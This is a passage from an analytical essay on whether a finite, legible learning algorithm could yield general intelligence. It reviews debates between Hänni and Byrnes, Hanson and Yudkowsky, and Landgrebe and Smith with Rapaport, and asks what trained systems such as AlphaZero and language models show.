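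Hänni himself raises an objection that weakens his stricter definition of an infinite endeavour. If the present state of the universe has a finite description, a Turing machine could start from it and go on to do mathematics, so there would be a finite set of instructions for mathematics. He replies that such a machine would keep reinventing its methods, so he would not call it a fixed protocol, though he admits that this notion needs to be more precise. But the machine is fixed in the sense the theorems use, as is any program that rewrites itself by a computable rule. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about what people can understand, and it does not support the view that minds exceed every program.

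In a footnote, Hänni mentions a second difficulty: he believes that "there's a unity to being good at things", but admits that this is hard to make sense of on his view. People who do well at one intellectual task tend to do well at others. If intelligence draws on a huge variety of separate inventions, we might instead expect a person's ability in algebra to be only weakly related to their ability in chemistry. He could answer that some components, such as language or the habit of checking one's work, are useful almost everywhere. A single learning method behind all the skills would also explain the pattern, and he leaves the matter open.

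### Byrnes's reply

In his comment on *an advent of thought*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, agrees that there are endlessly many concepts to learn, strategies for using them, and strategies for choosing among those strategies. But he thinks a finite and "legible" learning algorithm, one that people could read and understand, can find all of them. He thinks the genome builds such an algorithm into every human brain.

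Byrnes expects Hänni to object that no learning algorithm is best. He agrees but thinks this is unimportant. A learner that has seen A, B and C in that order ten times should probably expect C the next time it sees A and then B. It is less clear what it should expect after only two repetitions, or after 72 repetitions followed by two exceptions. The right setting for how readily it generalises depends on how regular the environment is and how harmful mistakes are, but a wide range of settings will produce a learner that works.

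Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Nobody found its ideal settings, but it still became far better than any person. Byrnes says that if ideal settings had halved its training from 40 million games to 20 million, they would have saved only about 12 hours.

The genome shows that the starting material for a human learner can be fairly small. It has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it fits in about 750 megabytes. The genome isn't the whole recipe, because it does nothing without a cell, and a child learns little without other people. Having the genome also doesn't mean we can read the learning algorithm from it. Another commenter, TAG, says he has seen many references to the brain's learning algorithm but has never seen anyone state it.

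TAG also doubts that learners differ only in their settings. A chimpanzee could not arrive at the general theory of relativity from any amount of evidence, because it could not form the hypothesis. People may also have blind spots that they would find hard to notice.

Byrnes thinks that no mathematics is permanently beyond people, except for mundane reasons such as having too few neurons. This is too strong if it covers the proof of every mathematical truth. If the brain's algorithm is a program and people would accept only true statements of arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that some truths would remain beyond them even with unlimited neurons. His reply to Hänni depends only on the weaker claim that the algorithm can keep acquiring useful concepts, and Gödel's theorem does not rule that out.

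### Hänni's answer

Hänni answers that the relevant question is how fast a system proves things, not whether it could prove them eventually. A program that tries every string of symbols will eventually find a proof of anything provable, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. He also thinks evolution is very unlikely to have given newborns anything close to an ultimate method for mathematics, since it barely produced even the wheel.

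More importantly, Hänni argues that people also acquire their ways of learning. A newborn has no language, yet most of what an adult learns depends on it. Hänni accepts that some learning machinery stays much the same throughout life, but he sees no reason to call it *the* human learning algorithm and treat everything acquired later as its output. Knowing the newborn's algorithm might be like knowing the laws of physics, under which evolution takes place but which do not explain how wings developed.

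A defender of Byrnes might say that people can reprogram themselves into whatever better system exists. Hänni replies that the original algorithm would then explain even less of what those people end up doing.

He agrees, however, that making an artificial copy of a newborn's mind is almost certainly a finite problem, and that such a copy could run at 100 times human speed. Byrnes's claim that a finite learning algorithm could produce superintelligence requires little more than this. The remaining dispute is about how much someone who knew that algorithm would understand.

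### Existence, understanding and optimality

Hänni and Byrnes can agree on so much because three different questions are involved.

Every program fails at some task, so competence in every domain has to mean something like the ability to learn any field that people have learned, about as well as they do. A finite program with this ability exists if everything that happens in human bodies and their surroundings is computable, apart from chance, because a simulation of humanity would have it. Penrose denies that human mathematical understanding is computable, but nothing in Hänni's notes supports this claim.

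AlphaZero's learning rules fit in a few pages, but a chess player who reads them won't learn why it plays a particular move. Engineers who train a neural network know the arithmetic each unit performs and the goal of the training, but they mostly don't know the algorithms the network learns. Hänni is right that this leaves a lot to discover.

But we can draw firm conclusions from a learning rule without knowing what the learner will find. For example, the bound on a mixture's extra loss holds for every sequence. Such guarantees also have limits. Legg proved that for any sound formal system, once the complexity is high enough, the system cannot prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence up to that complexity.

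No method is best for every problem. Byrnes is right that this hardly matters when the best settings would only halve the training time. It matters a great deal when one method takes a day and another takes longer than the age of the universe, like the program in Hänni's example that tries every string. To settle how important optimality is, we would need to know how much of people's speed at solving problems comes from what they are born with and how much from methods invented later, and neither Byrnes nor Hänni offers a measurement of this.

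### Architecture or content

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a similar question in 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design of a mind, and thought a few deep insights might produce a machine able to improve itself very quickly. Hanson emphasised content, the many separate pieces of knowledge and skill in a mind. He expected many organisations to build these gradually and share them, so no single machine would suddenly pull ahead.

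Experience up to then gave Hanson some support. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of attempts to build a program that could keep improving itself. The most promising were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which both worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was an illusion and called the idea the bootstrap fallacy. Hall points out that the failure of some programs cannot show that every possible program will fail.

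Lenat later built Cyc, a vast database of logically connected facts that people entered largely by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was not a promising route to machine intelligence, and Hanson disagreed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their debate, treats this as one of the easier predictions to judge. Today's leading systems learn from enormous collections of text and other data, so Yudkowsky was right about Cyc.

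A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reads Hanson as implying that deep learning could not work, because each skill would need custom engineering. If that was Hanson's view, language models are strong evidence against it, since one basic design learns translation, programming and chemistry.

Hanson's emphasis on content has held up better than his hopes for Cyc. Language models need huge amounts of data, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements. One could object that the basic design of both models is simple and that GPT-4 used far more computing power. A fairly simple architecture seems able to acquire an immense amount of content by itself, a possibility neither side of the 2008 debate emphasised.

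Hall also discusses a general reason to doubt that one learner could be both fast and broad. A learner needs built-in assumptions to learn anything, and stronger assumptions make it faster but narrower. This resembles the argument for specialisation from the no-free-lunch theorem, and it is reasonable if the assumptions never change, but a learner can also acquire assumptions. A new doctor has to consider many possible causes of a cough, while an experienced one knows which are common and checks those first. Experience lets the doctor learn the cause of a cough faster, and the doctor can still learn unrelated skills such as sailing.

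### Whether culture supplies the generality

Human abilities could come mainly from a general learning algorithm that people apply to whatever data they meet, or mainly from unusually general data that their culture gives to a more ordinary learning algorithm. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is the best-known argument for giving culture most of the credit.

One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian interior in 1861. They ran short of food in a region where the local Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local people also ate, but did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Their intelligence did not make up for lacking a method that others had developed over many generations.

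Yudkowsky used the Moon landings as evidence that human intelligence reaches far beyond the problems our ancestors faced. Supporters of the cultural view answer that the engineers relied on textbooks, test results and colleagues who had already built rockets. This rightly corrects the picture of a lone mind solving problems from scratch, but a theory of human generality must also explain how people came to write the first textbook on rockets.

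Comparisons can help separate the effect of culture from that of the learner. People born 20,000 years ago probably had much the same brains as people today, but none of them did calculus, so culture must account for a large part of the difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn calculus either, so the learner matters too. Hall adds the example of Neanderthals, whose technology, on the evidence he had, stayed almost the same for 100,000 years although their brains were about 10 per cent larger than ours. He infers that modern humans had a general-purpose ability that Neanderthals lacked. This is possible, but smaller or more isolated groups would also have had more trouble accumulating inventions.

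Hall finds the argument for a universal learner that is based on the scientific community the most convincing. Unlike an individual, the community doesn't forget, age or die, and there seems to be no upper limit to what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. So a machine might be a universal learner even if no single person is.

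Hall may be right that a community can go on learning long after its members would have stopped, but a few centuries of science cannot show that its learning has no limit. A community of programs in a computable world also amounts to one larger program, so learning through culture would still follow a fixed recipe.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that the required program can exist. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human-level intelligence would require emulating the brain in software. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that no mathematical model can predict such a system accurately enough.

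In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that artificial general intelligence is practically impossible with present methods. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but they do not prove that no other type could work. Rapaport also points out that a book they cite as an authority on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

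Rapaport also questions the need for emulation. An emulation would copy the brain's internal steps, but most AI researchers want only a machine that can do what people do, by whatever steps. He doesn't think the machine has to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport thinks they need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

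Rapaport's objections are convincing, and the demand for prediction is the weakest part of the argument. A computer that simulates dice cannot predict the next throw of the dice on your table, but its throws are just as good for playing a game. Likewise, a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what any particular person would have said.

### What trained systems show

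Trained systems provide some evidence on these disputes. AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with one learning method. Language models, which learn from general collections of text, run both the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents and the Google DeepMind system that proved rules for 11 six-state Turing machines.

These results count against the view that each skill must be engineered separately by hand. They also weaken any argument that relies on the failures of earlier systems to show that machines cannot contribute to mathematical research. They do not show whether one general method produced the success. A system may pass a wide range of tests because it has a good general learner, because its training gave it thousands of separate skills, or both. The Darwin Gödel Machine even gives Hänni some support, since its agents solved far more programming tasks after they acquired better tools,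 while using the same language model.

No test score can refute a theorem about diagonalisation, because such theorems show only that every program of a given kind fails at some task, and that task need not be on the test. A program that only stored the answers to a test would get full marks on it and still fail at almost everything else. If a language model and the software around it always respond within a time limit, they form a total procedure, so there is a halting question that they fail to answer correctly.

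High scores would not refute Penrose's claim either, because it is about what an ideal mathematician could establish and is compatible with any finite set of results.
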